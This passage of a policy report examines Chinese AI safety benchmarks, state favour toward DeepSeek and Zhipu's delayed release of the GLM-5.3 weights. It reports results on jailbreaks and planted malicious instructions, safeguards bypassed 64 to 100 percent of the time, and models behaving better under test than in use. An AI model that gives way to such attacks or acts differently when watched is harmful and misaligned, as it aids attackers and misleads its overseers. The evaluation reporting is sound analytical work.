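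The test for coding models has its own set of more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. CAICT turns fragments of real open-source code into risky requests and applies 13 attack methods to see whether the model will write something malicious.

### What the published rounds found

| Round | What CAICT tested | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Nine multimodal and seven language models, under attack | No scores attributed to companies |
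| 2025 | Hallucination in 15 models | Every model above 10 percent |
| July 2025 | 15 open-source coding models | One "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium, two high |
| Early 2026 | Agents that run on users' devices | Little harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks |

Hallucination means stating falsehoods as fact or giving an answer that doesn't fit the user's request. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that hallucination rates varied widely across the 15 models. CAICT puts the rate for multimodal models above 30 percent.

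In 2025, ChinAI wrote that the benchmark's scope was shrinking, based on first-quarter results that covered only hallucination. It corrected this after finding the coding tests. Concordia AI still describes the year's published results as narrower than the 2024 framework, which seems fair, since they covered only hallucination and coding security.

The coding results were the most relevant to frontier risk. AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and that 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40 percent of the time against advanced prompt attacks, and resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

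In February 2024, CAICT presented a draft standard for assessing coding models to more than 60 people at an AIIA meeting. The official summary of that meeting did not explicitly mention the use of such models for cyberattacks, but CAICT was measuring this by 2025.

Other tests focused more on content security. CAICT and Ant Group examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6 percent of it touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output tripled under attack.

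### Version 2.0

On February 10, 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark. It added a frontier safety category, which covers deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for agents and the platforms they run on, and for particular settings such as energy, finance and transport.

Concordia AI found that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks in the framework, and that it was unclear when CAICT would evaluate the rest. The announced tests included security checks of coding models and AI smartphones. These checks are useful but don't show whether a model would deceive its developer.

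CAICT's researchers also know that a model may behave better during a test than in ordinary use. Their report cites research that found this in reasoning models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters. If a good score became valuable, developers would have more reason to train for the test, and CAICT would need questions that neither the developers nor the models could recognize.

### A second benchmark under the same ministry

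In July 2026, another MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, invited companies and experts to help it build a safety benchmark. The centre argued that existing frameworks couldn't meet complex governance needs (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). CAICT belongs to the same ministry and had released version 2.0 only five months earlier, so the invitation looks like competition between institutes as well as a search for better tests.

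The planned benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. It will also cover 31 risks in five categories. The 2025 national standard also lists 31 risks, and the centre says it wants to support industrial compliance, so the two lists are probably the same or very similar. If they are, the benchmark will mostly measure what the CAC already checks during filing.

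Helping to build the benchmark would offer a company much the same early knowledge, influence and credit as helping to draft a standard. Its engineers could, for example, argue against questions that their model answers badly for harmless reasons. The company could gain these benefits even if its own model were unsafe, and Chen does not mention a safety record as a condition for joining. The centre published its notice on a Monday and set the application deadline for Tuesday, apparently the next day, which would have favored companies that already knew about the project.

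### How a good score could pay

Customers are the most plausible source of a reward. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that, according to several experts, companies take part in CAICT's evaluations largely so they can use their scores to show buyers that their products are good. By March 2024, CAICT had evaluated more than 60 large models from over 30 organizations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. The evaluations covered capability and service quality as well as safety.

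Some evidence suggests that companies get publicity from such results. A Baidu product's "highest level" rating in a CAICT assessment made the headline of a March 2024 article, though the assessment covered knowledge management, not safety. In September 2024, the phone maker OPPO's model got similar attention for its performance on SuperCLUE-Safety, a benchmark from a private Chinese testing group. Neither example shows that a customer chose a product because it was safer.

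Companies could register for CAICT's 2026 round, with tests in June and July, and CAICT planned to issue certificates and publish results afterward. The certificates could matter more if buyers such as banks or ministries required them in tenders, because an uncertified developer would then lose the contract however good its model was. ChinAI's account of the round mentions no tender, subsidy or approval that depends on the certificate. However, CAICT advises companies to set a safety baseline and test models in their intended setting before choosing one, and a buyer who followed that advice might find a certificate convenient.

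The state already issues formal AI security qualifications to companies that sell security services. In June 2026, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center published a guide to obtaining and keeping its level-one qualification for these companies. A developer can't use this qualification to show that its own model is safe, because it covers security work sold to others.

Firms would gain the most if a regulator accepted a test result as evidence. For the chatbot in the earlier example, which earns 5 million yuan a month, a certificate that cut two weeks from the filing review would be worth about 2.5 million yuan. But the CAC is not known to shorten its review for models that have passed CAICT's tests.

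On May 18, 2026, CNCERT announced a testing initiative guided by the CAC and other agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). CAC officials would presumably trust its results more than those from an MIIT institute. But Digital Policy Alert lists the initiative as still under deliberation and doesn't describe any benefit for companies that do well.

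The number of testers is a problem for companies. A city-level body joined them in March 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026). CAICT complains in its report that different institutions' results are hard to compare because the industry hasn't agreed on methods, data or measures. A developer that pays for one test can't be sure that a customer or official will accept it in place of another.

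### What anonymous results hide

CAICT usually doesn't say which company earned which score, which removes much of the reward for doing well. In the 2025 coding round, nine of the 15 models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Eleven models were medium or high risk, and at least five of those must have been Alibaba's, since only six models came from other companies. But readers can't tell whether DeepSeek's two models were among the best or the worst.

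Suppose a bank is choosing among four equally capable models for a contract worth 8 million yuan. If it can't tell which is safest, each developer has a 25 percent chance. If it could see each model's safety score, the developer of the safest might have a 60 percent chance. The extra 35 percentage points would add 2.8 million yuan in expected value, enough to justify 2 million yuan of safety work. If the results were anonymous, the developer would spend the 2 million and still have a 25 percent chance.

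There is a good argument for anonymity. CAICT can't compel companies to take part, and a developer that expects a poor score may stay away if customers and censors will see it. If only confident companies took part, the results would be better publicity but less informative. An anonymous round can include weaker models, which gives a more accurate picture of the industry, and it lets developers fix problems privately.

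This argument is much weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without the developer's help. All 15 coding models were open-source, so CAICT didn't need to protect their developers to get access. CAISI, a US government testing body, named Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in its published assessment and judged that the model probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. CAICT may have other reasons for discretion, such as keeping good relations with companies it wants in future rounds.

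As a compromise, CAICT could give each developer a certificate showing its model's risk level and let the developer decide whether to publish it. After the coding round, the developers of the four safest models would have had good reason to publish theirs. Customers who knew which models CAICT had tested could then infer that the other 11 were medium or high risk. The developers of the nine medium-risk models would want to publish too, so that nobody mistook their models for the two high-risk ones. Companies would therefore reveal most of the results themselves, but only if customers cared enough to ask.

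The value of a certificate would also depend on the pass mark. If CAICT certified coding models rated low risk or better, four of the 15 would have qualified. If it also accepted medium risk, 13 would have, and the certificate would hardly distinguish a careful developer from an average one. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes a five-point scale, from "Poor" to "Excellent", that compares each system with a reference drawn from models already available. With a scale like this, a company could be rewarded for improving, although MLCommons warns that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk.

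### Shanghai AI Lab's position

Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, was testing models for dangerous capabilities well before CAICT added such tests to its benchmark. In a January 2024 paper, its researchers checked whether models would help synthesize harmful compounds or write hacking tools based on known vulnerabilities. That June, the Lab's SALAD-Bench included biological, chemical and cyber weapons, along with the manipulation of users. The Lab's evaluation platform, OpenCompass, ranks Chinese and foreign models, mostly on capability but also on some safety tests.

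The Lab later worked with two other Chinese institutions on PACEbench, a more realistic test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Many older tests give a model one isolated weakness to exploit. PACEbench presents several machines without identifying the vulnerable ones, and requires the model to chain attacks together against real defenses. Seven leading models completed some of the simple tasks but did much worse on networks of several machines, and none got past defenses such as web application firewalls. Models have improved so much since those 2025 results that an official would need to rerun the test before relying on it.

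The Lab has been weak at keeping its tests current. Its FLAMES benchmark measures how well models follow values including fairness, legality and traditional Chinese morality. When ChinAI checked in 2025, the benchmark had not changed since December 2023. A company gains little from a high score on a test that no longer includes its competitors' latest models.

Although the Lab is a research institution, it is well connected to the regulator. By 2024, it was leading a safety evaluation working group under an industry association that the CAC manages. The group included CNCERT, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group and Alibaba's cloud business. Shanghai's cyberspace office proposed a guide to evaluating multimodal models, and the Lab drafted it with a police research institute, a local certification center and a SenseTime subsidiary. The Lab's director now chairs TC260's AI safety group.

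None of this is known to give the Lab power over a company or a say in filing decisions. It can download an open-weight model like anyone else, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before launch.

The CAC could solve the access problem without a new law by letting the Lab use the unfiltered test accounts that companies already provide for filing. It would have to decide how long the tests may take, because a careful evaluation that added a month to the review would put companies at a disadvantage when the testing was meant to reward them. It would also need a way to retest models after major updates.

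Officials would then need a pass mark and a reason to use it. TC260's safety group could turn the Lab's tests into a standard that limits how much help a model may give with a cyberattack. The CAC could promise a shorter review to developers that meet it, or cities could add the Lab's list of passing models to their subsidy rules. To reward voluntary effort, the standard would have to require more than a company must already do to launch a model.

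Foreign governments could provide part of the reward by recognizing the Lab's test results. Zhou Bowen, the Lab's director, wants countries to explore mutual recognition of such results. If a foreign regulator or large customer accepted the Lab's evaluation as evidence of safety, a Chinese developer could enter that market more easily even if the CAC offered no reward. Beijing would have to let the Lab share its methods, and the foreign regulator or customer would need to see them and repeat some of the tests.

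## DeepSeek and the political endorsement of leading firms

Faster review for well-tested models is still only a possibility, but Chinese leaders already grant companies political standing. No AI company has gained it faster than DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in Hangzhou in 2023 with backing from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. By November 2026, investors valued DeepSeek at more than 600 billion yuan, and its shareholders included China Mobile and a national investment fund.

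### The order of events

Officials might like DeepSeek because its models are good, because it gives them away, or because it signed a safety pledge and reported on it. The timing of particular favors rules out some of these explanations for them.

| Date | What DeepSeek did | What it got from the state |
|---|---|---|
| December 24, 2024 | Signed the AI Safety Commitments | |
| December 26, 2024 | Released V3 | |
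| January 20, 2025 | Released R1 | Liang joined a symposium with Premier Li Qiang |
| February 17, 2025 | | Liang attended Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs |
| July 2025 | Reportedly disclosed safety practices, with other signatories | |
| September 2025 | Published safety tests of R1 in *Nature* | |
| June 2026 | Closed its first outside funding round | About 2 percent of the money |
| October 2026 | Raised a second round | About 27 percent of the money |

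The premier wanted comments on the draft of the government's annual work report. Singer took Liang's invitation as a sign of growing interest in frontier AI at the top of government. Officials must have drawn up the guest list before R1 came out, so the worldwide excitement about R1 can't explain the invitation. V3 might explain it, as might V2, the cheap model that set off a price war in China in May 2024. The safety pledge also came before the invitation, but it preceded V3 by only two days, so the dates alone can't separate any effect of the pledge from that of V3.

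The guest list for Xi's February meeting is more informative. Alibaba's founder Jack Ma and Tencent's Pony Ma attended, and both their companies had signed the pledge. But Baidu had also signed, and its founder, Robin Li, was absent. Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree, which was not one of the 17 signatories, gave a speech. The meeting was for private business in general, including carmakers and a pig-feed producer, so an AI safety pledge is unlikely to have decided who came.

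DeepSeek's safety disclosures came months after both meetings, so they can't have earned it the invitations. In a fairly frank disclosure in *Nature*, the company's researchers rated R1's safety as moderate on its own, about level with an OpenAI model from May 2024, and better with DeepSeek's filters added. They also acknowledged that people could retrain the open model to remove its protections. No official is known to have praised the company for admitting this.

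Xinhua's *李强主持召开经济形势专家和企业家座谈会* (2026) names eight speakers at Premier Li Qiang's symposium of July 13, 2026, and Liang is not among them. The guests change each time, so this probably means little. Li's call that day for the large-scale commercial use of AI is more informative.

### What the state owns

Before June 2026, DeepSeek had never raised outside money. Many expected the state's chip fund to lead the first round, but *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang led it himself with about 20 billion of roughly 50 billion yuan. Few public documents describe the round, and one of the best came from the luggage maker Anhui Korrun. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports that a fund in which Korrun had invested paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek. That implies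 a value of about 351 billion yuan, while Jiang's source put it at 400 billion after the investment.

State investors were much more prominent in the second round. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), relaying The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, puts their share at about 27 percent of 105.5 billion yuan. The state investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two large brokerages. The national AI industry fund contributed 1 billion yuan to each round. In the first round, the fund got better terms than Tencent, which invested ten times as much. Every investor except the fund had to put their money into an entity held by Liang, give up their voting rights, and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner.

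Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) cites registration records showing that the second round's investment vehicle holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. If state investors own 27 percent of that vehicle, they hold about 4.7 percent of DeepSeek through it. The national fund's first billion bought about 0.25 percent at Jiang's valuation, which the second round diluted to 0.2 percent. By this rough calculation, the state's total stake is slightly less than 5 percent.

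Not all of this is an endorsement. China Mobile and the brokerages presumably also want a return, and *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes state-backed investment as a mainstay of Chinese technology generally. The Information's sources attributed the size of the round to rising Nvidia chip prices and fears of an AI bubble. No known account of either round mentions a safety condition.

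### Capability, openness and prestige

The simplest explanation of DeepSeek's rise is that it made Chinese AI look world-class. The Carnegie Endowment credits R1 with restoring the leadership's confidence after ChatGPT showed how far behind China was. State-owned companies and local governments then hurried to use DeepSeek's models, partly to show they were carrying out national policy.

DeepSeek's openness made this much easier, because a province can download an open-weight model, run it on its own servers and adapt it for its hospitals or tax offices at a fraction of the cost of training one. Every official who does this has a project to report and a reason to want DeepSeek to succeed. State media also emphasize the technology. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) described computing power as the central priority of the second round and mentioned a large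 data center DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia.

Liang seems to see the company's value in the same way. In May 2026, he spoke to investors at a meeting of nearly four hours. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, condensed his presentation into ten themes. Safety is not one of them, though an investor meeting is not where one would look for a safety plan. He expected models that learn continually to become able to research and build their own successors. Many safety researchers fear this, but the newspaper's digest presents it as just the next step in development.

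He also said that DeepSeek had intended to be open from the start, while Zhipu's openness felt "forced". His reasoning was partly commercial. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, which he thinks leaves outsiders who run the same model no room to undercut it. If he means this, DeepSeek would publish its models even without official approval, and the favor it gets for doing so has not changed its behavior.

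### Could signing protect a favored company?

Signing a safety pledge may help a company keep its standing even if it brings no new rewards. Suppose losing that standing would cost a developer 10 billion yuan in contracts, investment and goodwill. If signing lowers the chance of that loss by only 0.1 percentage points, it is worth 10 million yuan on average.

Some evidence supports this view. Alibaba and Ant Group learned in 2020 that leaders can withdraw their favor quickly. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that companies that used to set their own frontier safety policies may now hesitate to depart from the party's emerging norms. Now that Xi is warning about loss of control over AI, a famous developer that publicly refused a safety pledge would look at odds with him.

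But nobody has shown that the condition exists. Moonshot was not one of the first 17 signatories, although it could be among the five that joined later. It has not visibly suffered, and Jiang reports that it was valued at $30 billion in June 2026. That valuation reflects the judgment of investors, not officials, but investors would presumably notice political trouble.

Leading companies can't ignore a binding rule. In July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao announced that they were switching off customized agents before the CAC's rules on humanlike AI took effect, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested over lost chat histories. Alibaba evidently received no exemption, even though Jack Ma had attended Xi's meeting.

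The party norms that the Carnegie Endowment describes may also discourage some safety commitments. A company that watches those norms closely will sign what other national champions sign. It may be reluctant to go further, for example by publishing a danger threshold at which it would withhold a model, if no Chinese authority has asked for one.

### Do favored companies score better on safety?

The best-known comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The institute's staff collect evidence on more than 30 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Outside experts then grade each company on the US grade-point scale, where a C is worth 2 points.

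| Company | Signs of official favor | Grade, July 2025 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Investment from several city governments' funds | F (0.62) | D (1.12) |
| DeepSeek | Meetings with Xi and the premier, later state investment | F (0.37) | D (1.02) |
| Alibaba | Founder invited to Xi's meeting | Not graded | D− (0.98) |
| Moonshot | Little on public record | Not graded | Not graded |

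The highest grade in either edition was Anthropic's C+. Among the Chinese companies, the most celebrated did not score highest, but in December all three scored within 0.14 points of each other. With so few companies and such small gaps, the index can't show whether favor goes to safer or less safe developers.

The grading also depends heavily on what companies publish. The July edition acknowledged that self-governance and information sharing are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese developers already work under binding rules. DeepSeek's grade rose from F to D in five months, which may reflect better disclosure, different indicators or different graders as much as safer models.

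Direct tests avoid this problem. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing body, reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tried complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

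The gap is too large to be explained by how the agency presented its results, although an American agency has an interest in making Chinese models look bad and Chinese officials could easily dismiss its findings. DeepSeek's app also has filters that a downloaded model lacks. State investors bought stakes in the company the following year, so either they didn't believe the result or they didn't think it mattered much.

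They would find it harder to dismiss a test from Beijing-based Concordia AI, which launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in November 2025 with 50 models from 15 developers. The platform uses separate benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and safeguards in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, then combines the results into a risk index. A more capable model therefore needs stronger safeguards to keep the same score. If leaders favor companies for capability alone, those companies will tend to have higher risk scores unless their safeguards improve as fast as their models. But benchmarks like these can't show how a model behaves in a long real-world task or what else a company does to prevent misuse.

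### What favor costs

Official attention brought DeepSeek supervision well before state investment. According to the Carnegie Endowment, authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. The state had no known stake in DeepSeek at the time, so its later stake of about 5 percent is a poor measure of its influence.

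The travel limits may harm safety as well. China also told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Researchers who can't travel will find it harder to compare testing methods with foreign colleagues or build the trust that international safety agreements need.

Moving abroad no longer easily frees a Chinese AI company from Beijing's control. The agent company Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. 荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that several ministries started investigating within two weeks. The NDRC's investment review office prohibited the deal in April, and Manus said in August that it would stay independent. Companies can still raise money outside the mainland, as Zhipu and MiniMax did by listing in Hong Kong, but Beijing may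 block them from selling control to a foreign buyer.

Foreign customers also have concerns about DeepSeek. Italy's privacy regulator blocked its app in January 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices days later, over how the company handled data and its exposure to the Chinese state. The new shareholders give critics more grounds for concern. In *DeepSeek holt 31 neue Geldgeber in die zweite Finanzierungsrunde*, Dobler (2026) soon explained to European businesses what the ownership chain means for them. Beijing offers diplomatic support in return, but this does not win back customers. In October 2026, the commerce ministry publicly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

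### An exemption for open models

The clearest written favor for openness came on October 16, 2026, when China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed export controls on 40 technologies. Of these, 23 relate to AI, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Under the existing catalogue, companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a license to export restricted ones, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains.

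荣智慧 sets out the proposed tests for large models. Core model technology would be restricted if any one of these applied:

- the model took at least 10^26 computing operations to train
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the top ten in the world

The computing limit is unlikely to matter first. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (roughly, a word fragment) of training text. Liang told investors that the largest Chinese models activate only tens of billions of parameters at a time. A hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a tenth of the limit.

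Several models already meet the draft's size or ranking criteria. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. But the draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The exemption covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. Foreigners could still use ERNIE through an app or a paid connection, because the controls don't cover those. Baidu would need a license to transfer the underlying technology or install the model on a customer's servers abroad.

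The exemption will become more valuable as models grow. Global Times cites an analyst who expects most leading Chinese models to have between 5 and 8 trillion parameters by 2027. Models that large would need either the exemption or a license.

This is a regulatory favor in the full sense, because it is written down and a company can get it by choosing to publish. But it depends only on openness, so a developer that releases an untested model gets the same treatment as one that spends months checking whether its model helps with cyberattacks. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities, so its drafters recognize cyber risks. Yet open release spreads these abilities more widely than a private sale to one customer, and the developer can't take the weights back afterward.

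The exemption also leaves a gap that officials could use, because it covers technology that is already public, and a new model isn't public until its developer uploads it. China Money Network reports that officials plan to streamline licensing in general, but it is unclear whether a developer would need a license before uploading a new model. The ministry took comments until November 15 and has yet to publish a final list. If the final rules require a license for a first release, officials could approve developers faster if they have tested for dangerous capabilities, though the published descriptions of the draft mention no such test.

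## Zhipu and the safety promises made to foreign governments

Two months before the draft export controls appeared, Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, held back an open-weight model because of its hacking capabilities. Zhipu was also the first Chinese company to make safety promises to foreign governments, when it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Its record since then is a good test of what outsiders can get by asking a Chinese firm directly.

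### Who signed

The organizers of the Seoul commitments approached several Chinese companies before the summit. According to Singer, they saw that the commitments would need support from companies in the world's second AI power. Only Zhipu signed in time. MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by February 2025.

Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and DeepSeek did not join. Singer cautions that this wasn't necessarily for lack of interest, and their reasons have to be inferred. All six signed the AIIA's similar pledge seven months later, so they probably had no objection in principle to red-teaming or safety teams. But that pledge set no danger thresholds and had the backing of a Chinese ministry. A company of Alibaba's size might well hesitate to promise a foreign government that it would withhold a model, since Chinese officials might later want it released, while a startup looking for international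 recognition has less to lose.

Whether the three signatories asked Beijing first is also a matter of inference. China's government had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months before the Seoul summit, so a promise about frontier safety was consistent with its diplomacy. A manager could reasonably have signed without asking, and officials would have had little reason to refuse if asked. The signatures suggest that Beijing tolerated such promises, but they don't establish that it approved of them.

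Making safety promises to foreign governments doesn't seem to have hurt the three companies' standing in China. All three were among the first signatories of the AIIA's pledge, and Zhipu and MiniMax later listed their shares in Hong Kong. There is less evidence that the promises helped them, and Zhipu was not among the drafters of the 2025 generative AI standard.

In mid-2026, the commerce ministry called in leading AI companies, including Zhipu, to discuss export limits. Alibaba and ByteDance also attended, though neither had signed the safety commitments in Seoul. The quality of Zhipu's models explains its invitation better than the commitments it signed two years earlier.

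### What they owed

Most importantly, each signatory promised to publish a safety framework that set out its danger thresholds. For example, a framework might commit the company to withholding a model's weights if the model can break into well-defended systems in more than 10 percent of attempts, until outside testers confirm that the safeguards work. Outsiders could then check whether the company followed its rule.

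AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and described compliance elsewhere as patchy. The finding is more than a year old, and MiniMax or 01.AI may have published something since.

Political risk is a weak excuse for the delay. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, along with an analysis of the dangers posed by Chinese and foreign models. The Lab used testing software from the British government's AI safety institute. If a state-backed lab could publish this work at China's largest AI conference, a private company could probably have published a framework too. But it would have had to pay for the tests and accept a rule that might one day delay a product.

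### The release of GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which it made by training GLM-5.2 further without changing the underlying design. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that this training included practice at finding security flaws in controlled environments. The model got better at finding flaws, as Zhipu intended, and also got much better at turning them into working attacks.

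Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, acknowledges that these skills developed faster than the company expected. It gives the following scores.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Developing attacks on real vulnerabilities | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym | Tasks solved within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

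On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored the American models Zhipu compared it with. But it was still well behind at building attacks, since the best of those models scored 78 percent on ExploitBench.

Zhipu said it would delay releasing the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and would let selected security partners examine the model in controlled settings. The model was already on sale. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month and paid access for software developers. Zhipu also released the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, apparently while still withholding the main model's weights.

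Selling access to a model while withholding its weights makes some sense. Zhipu can refuse a dangerous request or close an abusive customer's account as long as the model runs on its own servers. Once people have downloaded the weights, it can do neither, and Zhipu admitted that it wouldn't be able to control how they used or changed the model.

Much of the reported testing examined what the model could do for defenders. Zhipu worked with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security teams including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. This work is useful and shows how capable the model is, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could get past the safeguards.

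*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Zhipu described three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. The screening and monitoring presumably run alongside the model, so someone who downloads it can leave them out.

The weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on August 28. Zhipu didn't release them under the permissive MIT license it had used for GLM-5.2 (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A license can restrict what honest companies do with a model, but it is unlikely to stop criminals. The model card later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

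The card includes no results from the two weeks of safety testing and sets no danger threshold. Readers therefore can't tell whether the testing changed the model, or what result would have made Zhipu wait longer.

Later tests suggest that the safeguards were weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques bypassed them between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers have an interest in this comparison because they work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, but GLM-5.3's weights are public, so anyone can repeat the test. CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on September 17.

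Zhipu met the Seoul commitments only partially, at best. It tested a dangerous capability, told the public about it and briefly withheld the weights. It didn't publish the rule behind its decision, and the safeguards it released were easy to defeat. Still, a Concordia AI researcher said they knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying the release of weights.

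### Why Zhipu waited

The simplest explanation is Zhipu's own, that its model had become much better at attacking software than its engineers expected and they wanted time to add protections. The model's ExploitBench score more than doubled, which supports this. A company that didn't care at all could have published the weights on the first day, as Chinese developers usually had. But two weeks is a short time to fix a serious problem, and Anthropic's results suggest that Zhipu didn't fix it.

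Officials had been talking to Zhipu about its models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) cites three people who said that the authorities had met leading companies over the previous month. The commerce ministry led the talks, and NDRC officials attended. They discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, open and closed, possibly including unreleased ones.

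The timing makes official pressure plausible, but Zhipu's conduct doesn't fit it very well. The officials wanted to keep valuable technology in China and feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model against Chinese interests. Releasing GLM-5.3 worldwide after two weeks addressed neither concern. If the ministry had ordered the delay, it would probably have lasted longer or ended with a release only in China. Neither Axios nor DeepLearning.AI mentions an official instruction in covering the launch, though they might not have known about a private one.

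Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing can certainly stop companies from releasing weights. The release of earlier models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 therefore implies that officials didn't consider the risk unacceptable. The same reasoning applies to GLM-5.3 after August 28. We can infer that officials let the release go ahead, but not who decided on the delay.

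Zhipu may also have been trying to head off a ban. In July, its founder, Tang Jie, argued publicly that security comes from openness (Popa 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Policy analysts were warning at the time that the rules might soon change (Shen 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). A short, well-publicized delay would help Zhipu argue that open developers can manage the risks themselves. If Zhipu feared losing its freedom to publish, it had reason to be cautious even without a reward. This is a reasonable guess about its motives, but ordinary caution would have looked the same from outside.

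The delay also helped Zhipu's business, because for two weeks no other company could download the model and sell access to it more cheaply. But if Zhipu had mainly wanted to keep out competitors, it could have waited longer or never released the weights. The publicity was probably worth more, because warning that a model is unusually good at hacking also advertises it. Zhipu used the launch to open a site listing the security flaws its models had found, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

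Commercial interest may also help explain why the safeguards were so light. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after guardrails on American models blocked its requests. Security teams are potential customers, and a model that often blocks questions about attacks is less useful to them. Zhipu would have had to weigh their complaints against the benefit of stopping criminals.

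Of Zhipu's possible motives, the Seoul commitments are the hardest to detect. Its decision resembles what it had promised, and employees who had worked on the promise may have pushed for the delay. But if the commitments had shaped the decision, Zhipu would probably have published a threshold, which was the central promise, and explained how GLM-5.3 compared with it. The model card includes neither a threshold nor a comparison.

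On this evidence, Zhipu probably decided for itself that some caution was needed, and chose a form that required little sacrifice and brought it attention. Official pressure may have made the choice easier. The foreign promise probably mattered least, although a company can take an idea from a commitment without citing that commitment.

### Moonshot and ByteDance

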